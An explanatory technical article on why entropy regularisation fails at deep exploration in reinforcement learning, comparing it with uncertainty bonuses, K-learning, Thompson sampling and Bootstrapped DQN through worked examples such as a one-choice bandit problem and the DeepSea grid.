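# Why entropy regularisation alone fails at deep exploration in reinforcement learning, and what uncertainty bonuses add

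## Exploration, entropy and uncertainty: the ideas needed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its own actions produce the data it learns from, so if it never tries an action, it learns nothing about where that action leads. Exploration is behaviour that gathers such information, and exploitation is behaviour that uses what the agent already knows to collect reward. The agent has to divide its time between the two.

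The usual way to make a modern agent explore is to keep its choices somewhat random, often with an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the agent for spreading probability over its actions. This is enough on many tasks, but it tends to fail when reward comes only after one long, particular sequence of actions, because independent random choices rarely produce that sequence. An *uncertainty bonus* also makes an agent try more things, but it does so by adding value to actions whose consequences the agent is unsure of, and it shrinks as data arrive.

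### States, values and the policy gradient

At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (such as a position in a maze or the pixels of a game), picks an *action*, then receives a numerical *reward* and the next state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of future rewards. This sum usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ ≤ 1 for every step of delay.

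Two functions predict the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *Bellman equation* ties them together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here r(s,a) is the average immediate reward and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. An action's value is its average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For an agent that always takes the best action, V(s) is the largest Q(s,a).

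An agent starts in the first room of a four-room corridor. In each room it can go forward or leave. Leaving ends the episode with no reward, while going forward from the fourth room gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and optimal play, going forward is worth 1 in room four, 0.9 in room three, 0.81 in room two and about 0.73 in room one. The first step gives no reward itself but still has value, because value passes backwards from the final reward. But an agent that has never reached that reward has received only zeros, and all its value estimates are zero too.

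Many agents adjust the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ (for a neural network, its weights):

g = average over sampled steps of ∇θ log π(a|s) · A(s,a)

The factor ∇θ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more probable. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. So the rule makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the difference.

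The average includes only the actions the agent took, so the agent can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose the worse action happens to return high rewards early. The update makes it more likely, so the agent samples it more and has fewer chances to find out that the other action is better. Once the policy puts 99% on the worse action, the agent tries the better one about once in a hundred visits.

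### Entropy and its two uses

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are in a given state:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

If a policy chooses between two actions with 50/50 probability, its entropy H is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two actions. At 90/10 it is 0.33, and at 99/1 it is 0.06. H depends only on these probabilities, not on how often the agent has tried each action or what happened when it did.

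The older use of entropy directly addresses the trap above. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, an agent that learns a policy and a value estimate from many copies of the environment running in parallel. They added the weighted gradient of the policy's entropy in each visited state to the policy gradient, and found that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from becoming deterministic while it was still suboptimal. They credit the technique to Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, whose entropy-maximising variant did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks.

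Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy and offers the same entropy bonus as an option "to ensure sufficient exploration". They left the bonus out of their comparison on seven simulated robot tasks. The policy already sampled its movements from a bell curve of adjustable width, so its actions were random even without the bonus.

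The newer use of entropy changes the goal. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* the agent maximises the sum over time of r + τH, where the weight τ is called the *temperature*, so entropy counts as a kind of reward at every step. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) developed soft Q-learning for this objective in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. They wanted policies that learn all the good ways of doing a task, partly so that an agent would not commit to the wrong one of several promising solutions, and partly so that a robot that had learned many ways to move could later specialise quickly. Soft actor-critic, which Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) call a popular representative of the approach in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, uses the same objective.

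The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ), with V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

This is a *Boltzmann policy*, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is the limiting case as rewards become infinitely large.

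*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls the A3C-style bonus "naive" and the entropy-in-the-return version "proper", because the naive gradient leaves out how an action affects later entropy. Suppose the agent in the corridor has never opened the last door, so every reward it has seen is zero, and γ is 1. With the naive bonus, the advantages are all zero and the entropy bonus alone pushes the policy to 50/50 in each room, so the chance of opening the door in any one episode is 1/16.

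Under the maximum-entropy objective with the same zero rewards, V(s) is τ times the logarithm of the number of different ways to finish the episode from s. The corridor allows five (leave from any of the four rooms, or open the door), and the best policy makes all five equally likely. The door now opens in one episode out of five, an improvement that arises because the objective takes later choices into account.

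But the agent looks ahead for choices, even when it already knows their outcomes. If leaving room one led to a lobby with twenty familiar, worthless exits, there would be 24 ways to finish. The maximum-entropy policy would then open the unopened door once in 24 episodes on average, less often than with the naive bonus. Walking through the lobby a million times would not change these numbers.

It is less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared the two versions on Atari games with a temperature of 0.01 and 320 million frames of play. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better, even though the settings were tuned only for the naive one. They also tested Q-learning, which learns Q(s,a) and derives its behaviour from it. Adding entropy to the return seemed to help a little, but an equivalent form that differed only by a constant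 at every step did worse than the standard algorithm. They suspected that the constant might explain the gain, because a positive constant encourages longer episodes.

Entropy can also help for reasons that have little to do with exploration. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that in some environments a more random policy smooths the training objective, connects separate local optima and allows larger learning steps. A higher score after adding entropy is therefore weak evidence that exploration has improved.

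### Being unsure and being random

Suppose a fair coin pays 1 on heads. After ten thousand tosses, an agent still cannot predict the next one, but it knows the coin's average payout almost exactly and would learn almost nothing from more tosses. A coin it has never tossed may have a higher or lower average payout, and the agent could learn a good deal about it from a few tosses. The agent has *epistemic uncertainty* about this second coin, which comes from lack of data and which more experience would remove. The uncertainty that remains about the first coin is only the inherent noise in each toss.

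*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) stresses the difference between a distribution over the returns an agent might receive and a distribution over what the true value might be. Exploration needs the second, which narrows as data arrive, whereas the first describes noise and stays wide however much the agent learns.

An entropy bonus measures how random the policy is, not how uncertain the agent is about rewards. For a policy that chooses between two coins with equal probability, the bonus is ln 2 whether the coins have never been tossed or have been tossed a million times. *POETS* (2026), a work on optimising language models with ensembles of policies, argues that entropy terms and penalties for straying from a reference policy both prevent collapse, but that neither makes the policy explore widely while uncertainty is large and then settle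 on the best policy.

*Dithering* is exploration by independent random deviations at each step, without regard to what is unknown. The simplest form takes the action that looks best most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise. Another samples from a Boltzmann policy over estimated values. Osband and colleagues point out that a dithering agent keeps sampling an action long after the data have shown it to be poor. *Directed* exploration uses knowledge gathered along the way, such as which actions the agent has rarely tried. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the split between undirected and directed methods to 1992. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, observe that practical deep reinforcement learning still relies largely on local action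 noise that is independent from one step to the next.

An agent that directs its exploration can still fail to get through the corridor. Suppose it takes an action only when that action gives a reward or immediately teaches it something, which Osband and colleagues call myopic exploration. Once the agent knows that going forward from room one leads to room two, it learns nothing more from that step and stops taking it, with the last door still shut. It needs *deep exploration*, which means choosing actions now for the information they make reachable several steps later. According to *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), provably efficient methods must direct exploration towards informative states and actions and keep it consistent over multiple time steps. Choosing randomly and independently at each step meets neither requirement. DeepSea, a grid test problem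 in which only one exact sequence of N actions reaches the reward, isolates the second requirement.

### Turning ignorance into value

The simplest uncertainty bonus counts. If n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

b(s,a) = c/√n(s,a)

for some constant c. The square root comes from statistics: the typical error of an average over n independent samples shrinks as 1/√n. Four tries halve the bonus, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. For an action the agent has never taken, a common convention sets n to 1 to keep the bonus finite.

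Such a bonus drives deep exploration because of the Bellman equation. In the original corridor, with c = 1 and no discounting, suppose the agent has gone forward 100 times from room one, 25 times from room two, 4 times from room three and never from room four. The bonuses for going forward are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The agent has left from room one 64 times, so leaving there carries a bonus of 0.125. If it compared only the two immediate bonuses in room one, it would leave.

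Adding each bonus to the reward at its step and applying the Bellman equation backwards from the far end of the corridor gives going forward a value of 1 in room four, 1.5 in room three, 1.7 in room two and 1.8 in room one. Leaving is worth only 0.125, so the agent walks the whole corridor in a single episode. If there is no reward behind the door, its bonus shrinks with each further visit, and the values in the earlier rooms fall too.

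A bonus added to the reward at each step is called a *reward bonus*. A large part of its appeal is that any standard algorithm can learn from the altered rewards. According to O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, much earlier work took this approach. It has good guarantees when there are few enough states to list in a table and the agent can solve the altered problem exactly, but it has been hard to get the same performance with neural networks.

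There is also a statistical objection to bonuses that are uncoupled across states, which Osband and colleagues criticise. The corridor shows one way such bonuses can mislead. Summing them to 1.8 treats the agent's errors as perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, their variances add instead, and the uncertainty about the whole walk is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 1), or about 1.14. The gap widens as the path gets longer, so the agent spends more effort trying to reduce uncertainty that is not there.

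With a *value bonus*, the agent estimates how unsure it is about the return that follows an action and adds that amount to the action's estimated long-term value, Q, when it chooses. In DEVOTE, the algorithm of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, one network learns value from the task's reward alone, and a separate one learns how much novelty lies ahead. An exploring policy maximises the weighted sum of the two, while another policy maximises task value alone. This separation keeps the novelty bonus out of the estimate of task value. Learning is still difficult because the measure of novelty changes as the agent explores. In a maze without rewards, the exploring policy eventually stalled unless the researchers regularly moved its weights partway back to a random initialisation.

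*Thompson sampling* explores deeply without a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments or value functions, samples one at the start of each episode, and acts as if it were true until the episode ends. If the agent gives even odds to a reward behind the last door, then in about half its episodes it samples a version with the reward and goes forward four times in a row. Its behaviour varies randomly between episodes but stays consistent within each one, which resampling at every step would prevent. Osband and colleagues note that a 1998 algorithm by Dearden and co-workers does not explore deeply because it resamples at every step.

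Theorists compare such methods by their *regret*, the reward lost over the whole of learning compared with always acting optimally. Over L episodes, regret is the sum of the gaps between the optimal value of the starting state and its value under the policy the agent actually followed. An agent that never opens the last door loses 1 per episode. An agent that knows the corridor perfectly but still leaves each room with probability 1%, because something keeps its policy random, loses about 0.04 per episode for as long as it runs. A sensible learner's average loss per episode should fall towards zero. Regret therefore grows both when an agent explores too little and when it fails to stop exploring.

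O'Donoghue writes that entropy regularisation by itself "only encourages local dithering". Haarnoja and colleagues list improved exploration among the benefits of putting entropy in the return. The arithmetic supports them on the plain corridor, with one episode in five against one in sixteen, but the lobby with twenty exits reverses the result. Both positions depend on whether randomness over actions ever amounts to seeking what is unknown, which can be tested on anything from a one-step choice to the training of a language model.

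## One untested action among many: the failure without any long sequence

Random choice does badly in the corridor because it rarely makes four good choices in a row. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem where it still does badly even though each episode is a single choice among N actions. In this problem, which the paper calls Problem 1, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The other N − 2 actions all give 1 − ε, slightly less than action 1. The agent knows everything except whether action 2 gives +2 or −2.

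Trying action 2 once reveals its reward. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2 and has lost nothing. If it is −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with action 1 and goes back to action 1 for good. The average regret is 1.5. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that no learner has lower average regret, provided the chance of the good version times the number of episodes exceeds 3.

Thompson sampling does nearly as well. It tries action 2 with probability one half in each episode until it has seen the result. In the good version, it waits one episode on average before trying the action and loses 1 unit of reward. In the bad version, it loses nothing by waiting and 3 units by trying the action. The average loss over the two versions is 2.

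### What a Boltzmann policy does

Before action 2 has been tried, its average value is 0, halfway between +2 and −2. In a one-step problem, soft Q-learning is a Boltzmann policy that chooses each action in proportion to its weight, exp(β × average value), where β = 1/τ is the inverse temperature. With N = 100, ε = 0.001 and β = 5, action 2 has weight exp(0) = 1, action 1 has weight 148, and the 98 actions slightly worse than action 1 have about 148 each. The policy therefore tries action 2 with probability about 0.00007, or once in about 14,600 episodes. At β = 10 the probability is about 0.0000005.

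The policy uses 99% of its episodes on the 98 actions with a reward of 0.999, even though the agent has enough information to rule them all out as the best action.

Tuning the temperature does not solve the problem. Lowering it makes the agent try action 2 even less often, and raising it can at most make the choice uniform, which gives action 2 a 1 in 100 chance. Even if the agent acts perfectly once it has seen action 2's payoff, uniform choice has an expected regret of about 51 with 100 actions and about 500 with 1,000. With β = 5 and 100 actions, that regret is about 7,300 if the run is long enough.

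O'Donoghue and colleagues report that soft Q-learning's regret grows linearly with N at the best setting, β → 0, and would typically grow exponentially for β above 0. "Exponentially" here probably means in β, because the expected wait before the untested action is first tried is roughly N × exp(β). Doubling N doubles that wait, while adding 1 to β multiplies it by about 2.7.

### Averaging the exponential

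The repair changes the order of two operations. The Boltzmann policy averages action 2's possible payoffs and then takes the exponential, which gives exp(0) = 1. If it takes the exponential of each possible payoff first and then averages, at β = 5 it gets the mean of exp(10) and exp(−10), about 11,000. Turned back into units of reward, this is the action's *certainty-equivalent value*:

(1/β) log E exp(βX)

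Here X is the action's unknown average payoff and E averages over the agent's beliefs about it. If the agent knows an action's payoff, the formula returns that payoff.

| β | Certainty-equivalent value of action 2 | Chance of trying it, using its average (0) | Chance of trying it, using the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 0.00007 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 |

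A low temperature (large β) magnifies the effect of any gap between action values. If values are averages, action 2 is worth 1 less than its rivals, which multiplies its odds against each of them by exp(−β). If values are certainty equivalents, action 2 is worth more than its rivals once β exceeds about 0.6, and nearly 1 more when β is large, so its odds grow roughly as exp(β). At β = 1, the 99 rivals together are still more likely to be chosen.

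The temperature also affects the value itself. As β rises, the exponential gives more weight to the good case, and the certainty equivalent climbs from the average, 0, towards the best possible payoff, 2. The gap between the certainty equivalent and the average is an uncertainty bonus. For a bell-shaped belief with variance σ², the bonus is exactly βσ²/2, so it shrinks as data reduce the variance. In Problem 1 it vanishes after one try, because the agent then knows the payoff. If that payoff was −2, the chance of a second try at β = 5 is about three in a billion.

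K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, extends this idea to problems with many steps and sets β automatically. The quantity (1/β) log Σ exp(β × certainty equivalent), summed over the actions, is an upper bound on the expected value of the best action, and K-learning picks the β that makes this bound as tight as possible. For Problem 1, O'Donoghue and colleagues give a β of about 10.2 and a probability of about 0.94 of trying action 2. For N = 100, the same rule gives 7.7 and 0.92. Once the agent has seen action 2's payoff, the best β is infinite and the policy takes the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues bound K-learning's regret at 2.2, which is loose for N = 100, where the expected regret is about 1.54.

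The K-learning policy provably stays within a bounded distance of the true probabilities that each action is best. The distance is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that might be best. Variational methods, the usual way to approximate a difficult distribution with a simpler one, generally measure the distance in the other direction, which allows a policy to leave out such an action.

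The certainty equivalent has to average over what the agent does not know, and it gives the wrong value if it averages over noise. Suppose action 2 paid +2 or −2 at random on each try. Its average payoff would be 0, and a learner should soon drop it. But a certainty equivalent taken over single payoffs would stay at 1.86 however many times the agent tried the action, so the agent would keep choosing it. Levine describes the same fault when exact inference is applied to an environment with random transitions. The value of an action then includes log E exp(V) over possible next states, so one lucky outcome dominates and the agent takes extreme risks. He removes the effect by constraining the inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats this optimism as an artifact.

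### Learning the averages from data

In Problem 1 the agent starts with correct beliefs. More often it has to estimate each action's average payoff from noisy samples. When the agent makes the same one-step choice many times, this problem is called a *multi-armed bandit*, and each action is an "arm". In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) studied the common method of applying a Boltzmann policy to the observed averages and raising β over time. They found that this method has to meet two incompatible requirements.

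First, β must rise fast enough. Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by 0.1, and the agent's estimates of both are exact. If β is 2 log t at round t, the policy still has about a 6% chance of picking the worse arm in round one million. To keep the total loss low, β would have to rise about as fast as log t divided by the gap, which is 10 log t here.

Second, β must not rise too fast. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a better one gives 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. The first few tries of the better arm may all give 0. Its observed average is then 0, and the agent chooses it in round t with probability at most exp(−β/2). If β has been growing faster than 2 log t from the start, the sum of these probabilities over all later rounds is finite. The agent then has a positive probability of never trying the better arm again, in which case its regret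 grows in proportion to time.

A schedule that holds β constant for a while and then raises it sharply achieves regret that grows only logarithmically, but setting it requires knowing the gap and the number of rounds in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the standard method is no more effective than the simplest dithering.

Sampling from a Boltzmann policy is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise to each arm's average and taking the arm with the highest total. The noise has the same scale, 1/β, for every arm. Their fix replaces this shared scale with a separate one for each arm, C/√n after n tries, which has the same form as the count bonus. In the example above, the unlucky arm keeps its large noise for as long as the agent ignores it, so its chance of another try no longer shrinks to zero.

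The resulting algorithm, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, does not require the gap or the number of rounds as input. With K arms and T rounds, its regret is at most of order √(KT) log K, and the log K factor is provably unavoidable for this algorithm. The policy is still random, but the amount of randomness now depends on how much data the agent has on each arm.

### The dispute over "RL as inference"

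O'Donoghue and colleagues use Problem 1 to challenge "RL as inference", also called "control as inference", a framework behind many maximum-entropy algorithms. Levine's tutorial is the standard statement of it. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). He then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions probably led to that. When the environment has no randomness, the result is the maximum-entropy policy.

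In Problem 1 the true chance that action 2 is best is one half, and each of the 98 slightly worse actions has no chance of being best. At β = 5, however, the framework's "posterior" gives action 2 a probability of 0.00007 and the 98 others a combined 0.99. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty, here the agent's uncertainty about the rewards, and that its language of optimality and posterior inference hides this.

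The framework recasts control, the problem of acting well in a known system, so that people can apply the tools of probabilistic inference to it. Its best defence is that it was never meant to estimate unknown rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the framework as "computation, not statistical inference". *Follow the Winners* (2026) lists its benefits to researchers, including planning methods borrowed from particle filtering and a natural way to keep approximate policy updates from going too far. O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves accept that its algorithms are easy to implement and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

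This defence doesn't cover Levine's claim that the framework's benefits include "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization". Problem 1 is a counterexample to that as a general claim. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) traces all of the framework's exploration to the entropy of the actions.

The 2020 paper seems to have drawn no direct published rebuttal, and later work has mostly tried to put the missing uncertainty back. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the exponentiated reward with the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy would visit a state and take a given action there. Its approximation gives each state and action its own amount of optimism and entropy. *EUBRL* (2025) keeps the optimality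 variable and adds a second one for uncertainty, so that the agent pursues information where it is unsure and reward where it is confident.

### When ignoring uncertainty does no harm

*Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) treats the maximum-entropy objective as the goal itself. It measures regret as the distance between the agent's choices and the Boltzmann distribution over the true rewards. Matching that distribution is the right goal if variety is itself wanted, as in recommending products, and an algorithm with little or no deliberate exploration is nearly optimal for it. The result no longer holds as the temperature goes to zero, because the goal then becomes finding the single best action.

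Even when the goal is to find the best action, uncertainty matters less if good actions are plentiful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, analysed a Boltzmann policy with a rising β shared by all arms, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed can fail with two arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability, and the chance that this probability is within δ of 1 is roughly proportional to δ. When the number of arms is about the square root of the number of rounds T, regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. When the policy picks an arm other than the one that looks best, that arm is usually nearly as good.

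The same thing happens in Problem 1, where straying lowers the reward by only 0.001, but there one action may give twice the reward of anything the agent has seen. Overman and Bayati's assumptions exclude such an action, since no arm can average more than 1 and many come close. Their algorithm also begins by trying every arm once, which would be enough to solve Problem 1, but this opening round takes many steps when there are many arms. In their simulations with many arms, versions that skipped it and scored arms from prior beliefs did better than every alternative tested, including Thompson sampling.

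An agent can also explore too much. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) gave agents 1,000 rounds and increased the number of arms from 10 to 1,000. Thompson sampling's regret climbed because it kept trying arms it had no time to learn about. Osband's alternative usually takes the action that looks best and only occasionally considers others. These qualify if their expected improvement over the current best, multiplied by how surprising the choice would be, exceeds a fixed threshold. With his settings, and untested arms whose success rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent stops trying new arms once its best one succeeds about 86% of the time. This method matched Thompson sampling with 10 arms, and its regret stayed nearly flat as the number grew.

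Action 2 in Problem 1 would easily qualify. Its expected improvement over action 1 is 0.5, because it has a 50% chance of gaining 1. With the surprise factor at its cap of 10, the product is 5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1.

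## A grid with one rewarding path: DeepSea

In Problem 1 the agent could learn all it needed from a single try of action 2. DeepSea puts the unknown action at the end of a long path on which every step gives slightly less immediate reward than the alternative. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) defines it on a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts each episode in the top-left cell. At every step it drops one row and moves one column left or right (a left move at the left edge keeps it in the same column), so an episode lasts N steps. Moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N and moving left gives 0. An agent that moves right at every step reaches the bottom-right corner and collects an extra reward of 1, the treasure.

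The agent has two actions, and a random pattern, fixed for the whole run, sets which one moves it right in each cell, so it can't win by repeating one action.

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) gives a return of 0.99 for the all-right path and −0.01k/N for any other path that moves right k times. So until the agent finds the treasure, all its data suggest that moving left is better everywhere.

An agent that chooses at random finds the treasure with probability 2^−N per episode. That is 1 in 1,024 at N = 10, about 1 in a million at N = 20 and about 1 in 10^15 at N = 50. At a thousand episodes a second, the agent would take about 36,000 years on average to find the treasure at N = 50.

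| N | State–action pairs the agent can reach | Action sequences | Chance that 10,000 random episodes include the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1,024 | 99.99% |
| 20 | 420 | about 1 million | 0.95% |
| 50 | 2,550 | about 10^15 | about 1 in 110 billion |

An agent that chooses moves at random is searching among sequences of moves, and the number of sequences doubles with every extra row. The grid has only N(N + 1) separate moves to try, a left and a right in each reachable cell, so an agent that keeps track of which ones it has tried faces a much smaller problem.

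An agent that learns from the penalties for moving right is less likely to reach the treasure than one that picks actions uniformly at random. If the agent takes the action it estimates to be best 90% of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise, it moves right only 5% of the time once it has learned that doing so is penalised. At N = 10, its chance of reaching the treasure is then about 1 in 10 trillion per episode.

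### Why future entropy gives no direction

In the four-room corridor, counting future entropy helped because leaving early cut off later choices. DeepSea has no early exits.

Let V_m be the soft value of a cell with m steps left, with V_0 = 0, and ignore the cost of moving right for the moment. Before the agent has seen the treasure, all its reward estimates are zero. Both actions lead to cells with m − 1 steps left, so both are worth V_{m−1}, and

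V_m = τ log(2 exp(V_{m−1}/τ)) = V_{m−1} + τ ln 2

Repeating this gives V_m = m τ ln 2, which does not depend on the column. A cell one step from the treasure has the same soft value as a cell at the far left of the same row, because each still has two actions. The policy therefore chooses each direction with probability 1/2.

The cost of moving right changes the odds of a right move from even to exp(−0.01/(Nτ)). At N = 20 and τ = 0.01, the agent moves right with probability 48.8%, and its chance of completing the path falls from 1 in 1.05 million to about 1 in 1.7 million. At τ = 0.001, the chance is about 1 in 290 million.

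A higher temperature reduces the effect of the penalty, but it can only raise the chance of finding the treasure to 2^−N per episode, and it hurts performance once the treasure is found. Even when the agent knows where the treasure is, its best maximum-entropy policy picks each path with probability proportional to exp(return/τ). The agent collects the treasure in most episodes only if the one path of value 1 outweighs the 2^N − 1 worthless ones, which at N = 50 requires a temperature below about 0.029. At τ = 0.05, it would collect the treasure in fewer than one episode in two million.

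### Two recursions side by side

K-learning, the method that solved Problem 1 with a certainty-equivalent value, also works over many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues set its recursion next to that of soft Q-learning:

Soft Q-learning: Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

K-learning: K(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + σ²/(2τ n(s,a)) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here r̂ and P̂ are the agent's current average beliefs about rewards and transitions, n(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the action, and σ is a constant that sets its initial uncertainty. Both methods compute V(s) as τ log Σ exp(value/τ) over the actions and follow a Boltzmann policy over these values. K-learning differs by adding the term σ²/(2τn) and changing the temperature between episodes on a schedule.

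The extra term is the one-step bonus for a Gaussian belief with variance σ²/n. At a fixed temperature τ, it would shrink as 1/n, but the temperature schedule makes it shrink as 1/√n, like the count bonus. Suppose a single state has A actions, each tried n times and each with the same average reward. K-learning's value exceeds that average by σ²/(2τn) + τ ln A, where the first term is the bonus. The sum is smallest at τ = σ/√(2n ln A), where the bonus equals σ√(ln A/(2n)). Because this temperature also falls as n grows, the policy becomes less random as the agent learns.

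According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, K-learning's regret bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

### Eight episodes on a 4×4 grid

A small grid shows how the bonus propagates. Suppose the agent knows where each move leads but not what reward it gives. The bonus for an action is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, so an untried action gets 1 and an action tried once gets 1/2. The temperature is low enough that the agent takes the action with the highest K-value. It breaks ties by moving left, since moving right carries a small penalty. The values below leave out this penalty, which is only 0.0025 per move.

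| Episode | Value of left at the start | Value of right at the start | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | left, left, left, left |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.00 | right, left, right, left |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.50 | left, right, left, right |
| 4 | 2.83 | 3.50 | right, right, left, right |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | left, right, right, left |
| 6 | 2.08 | 2.83 | right, right, right, left |
| 7 | 2.08 | 2.08 | left, right, right, right |
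| 8 | 1.70 | 2.08 | right, right, right, right |

Before episode 8, the only untried action in the grid is the right move in the bottom-right corner, which has a bonus of 1. One row up, a right move adds a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In row two, a right move is worth 0.33 + 1.5 = 1.83, and at the start it is worth 0.25 + 1.83 = 2.08.

In row two, the agent has gone right twice and left once, so the immediate bonus is higher for left (0.5) than for right (0.33). Including the later bonuses makes the total higher for right (1.83) than for left (1.5), so the agent goes right and continues to the corner.

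The bottom row has eight actions, and the agent tries a different one in every episode. It finds the treasure last, which is the worst case, but this takes only 8 episodes, against an average of 16 for a coin-flipping agent. From then on the right-hand path is worth 1 more, and the agent repeats it until the bonuses elsewhere add up to more. The difference between the two agents is small at N = 4, but at N = 50 the bottom row has 100 actions, while there are about 10^15 possible action sequences.

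O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the harder version, in which the agent also has to learn where its moves lead. Their agents kept tables of beliefs and planned exactly before each episode. Learning time grew modestly with grid size for K-learning and Thompson sampling, while soft Q-learning scaled poorly. All three agents started with the same priors and used the same planning procedure, so the comparison comes close to isolating how they treat uncertainty.

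### Committing to one guess for an episode

With a neural network, the agent no longer has a separate count for each cell. The best-known substitute builds on DQN, a network that learns Q(s,a) by moving its estimate towards the observed reward plus the value of the best next action. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and co-workers introduced in 2016, works as follows:

1. The agent keeps an ensemble of K value networks, for instance 20.
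2. Each network trains on its own random resampling of the agent's experience, so the networks disagree where data are scarce.
3. At the start of an episode the agent picks one network at random and takes that network's preferred action at every step until the episode ends.

This approximates Thompson sampling, with the ensemble representing the agent's beliefs. The third step matters most on DeepSea. If one network in 20 gives right the higher value in every cell along the path, the agent reaches the corner the first time it picks that network, which takes 20 episodes on average if the network keeps ranking right higher. If the agent picked a new network at every step, and half of them ranked right higher in any given cell, the chance of a complete path would again be 2^−N.

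Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, explains why resampling alone gives little guidance here. Early on, the agent's experience contains no rewards, so no resampling of it does either. The networks all learn the same thing, and their estimates for cells the agent has never seen tend to agree as well.

Randomised prior functions, which Osband and co-workers added in 2018, keep the disagreement alive. Each ensemble member k adds a second network that never trains:

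Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + c · p_k(s,a)

Here f_k is the part that learns, p_k is a network with fixed random weights and c sets its scale. Suppose c · p_k is 0.6 for some right move. If the agent has tried that move many times and its value is 0, training pushes f_k to −0.6, which cancels the offset. If the agent has never tried it, no data pushes f_k to −0.6, so the member's estimate stays near 0.6. Bellman updates then pass this optimistic value back to earlier cells, just as they passed back the untried corner's bonus in the 4×4 grid. Another member has a different offset, so it leads the agent to explore somewhere else.

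In their benchmark, Osband and colleagues ran Bootstrapped DQN, plain DQN and A2C (a version of A3C whose parallel copies update together) on grids from N = 10 to N = 50, for 10,000 episodes each. The network's input was the agent's position. Only Bootstrapped DQN kept learning as the grids grew.

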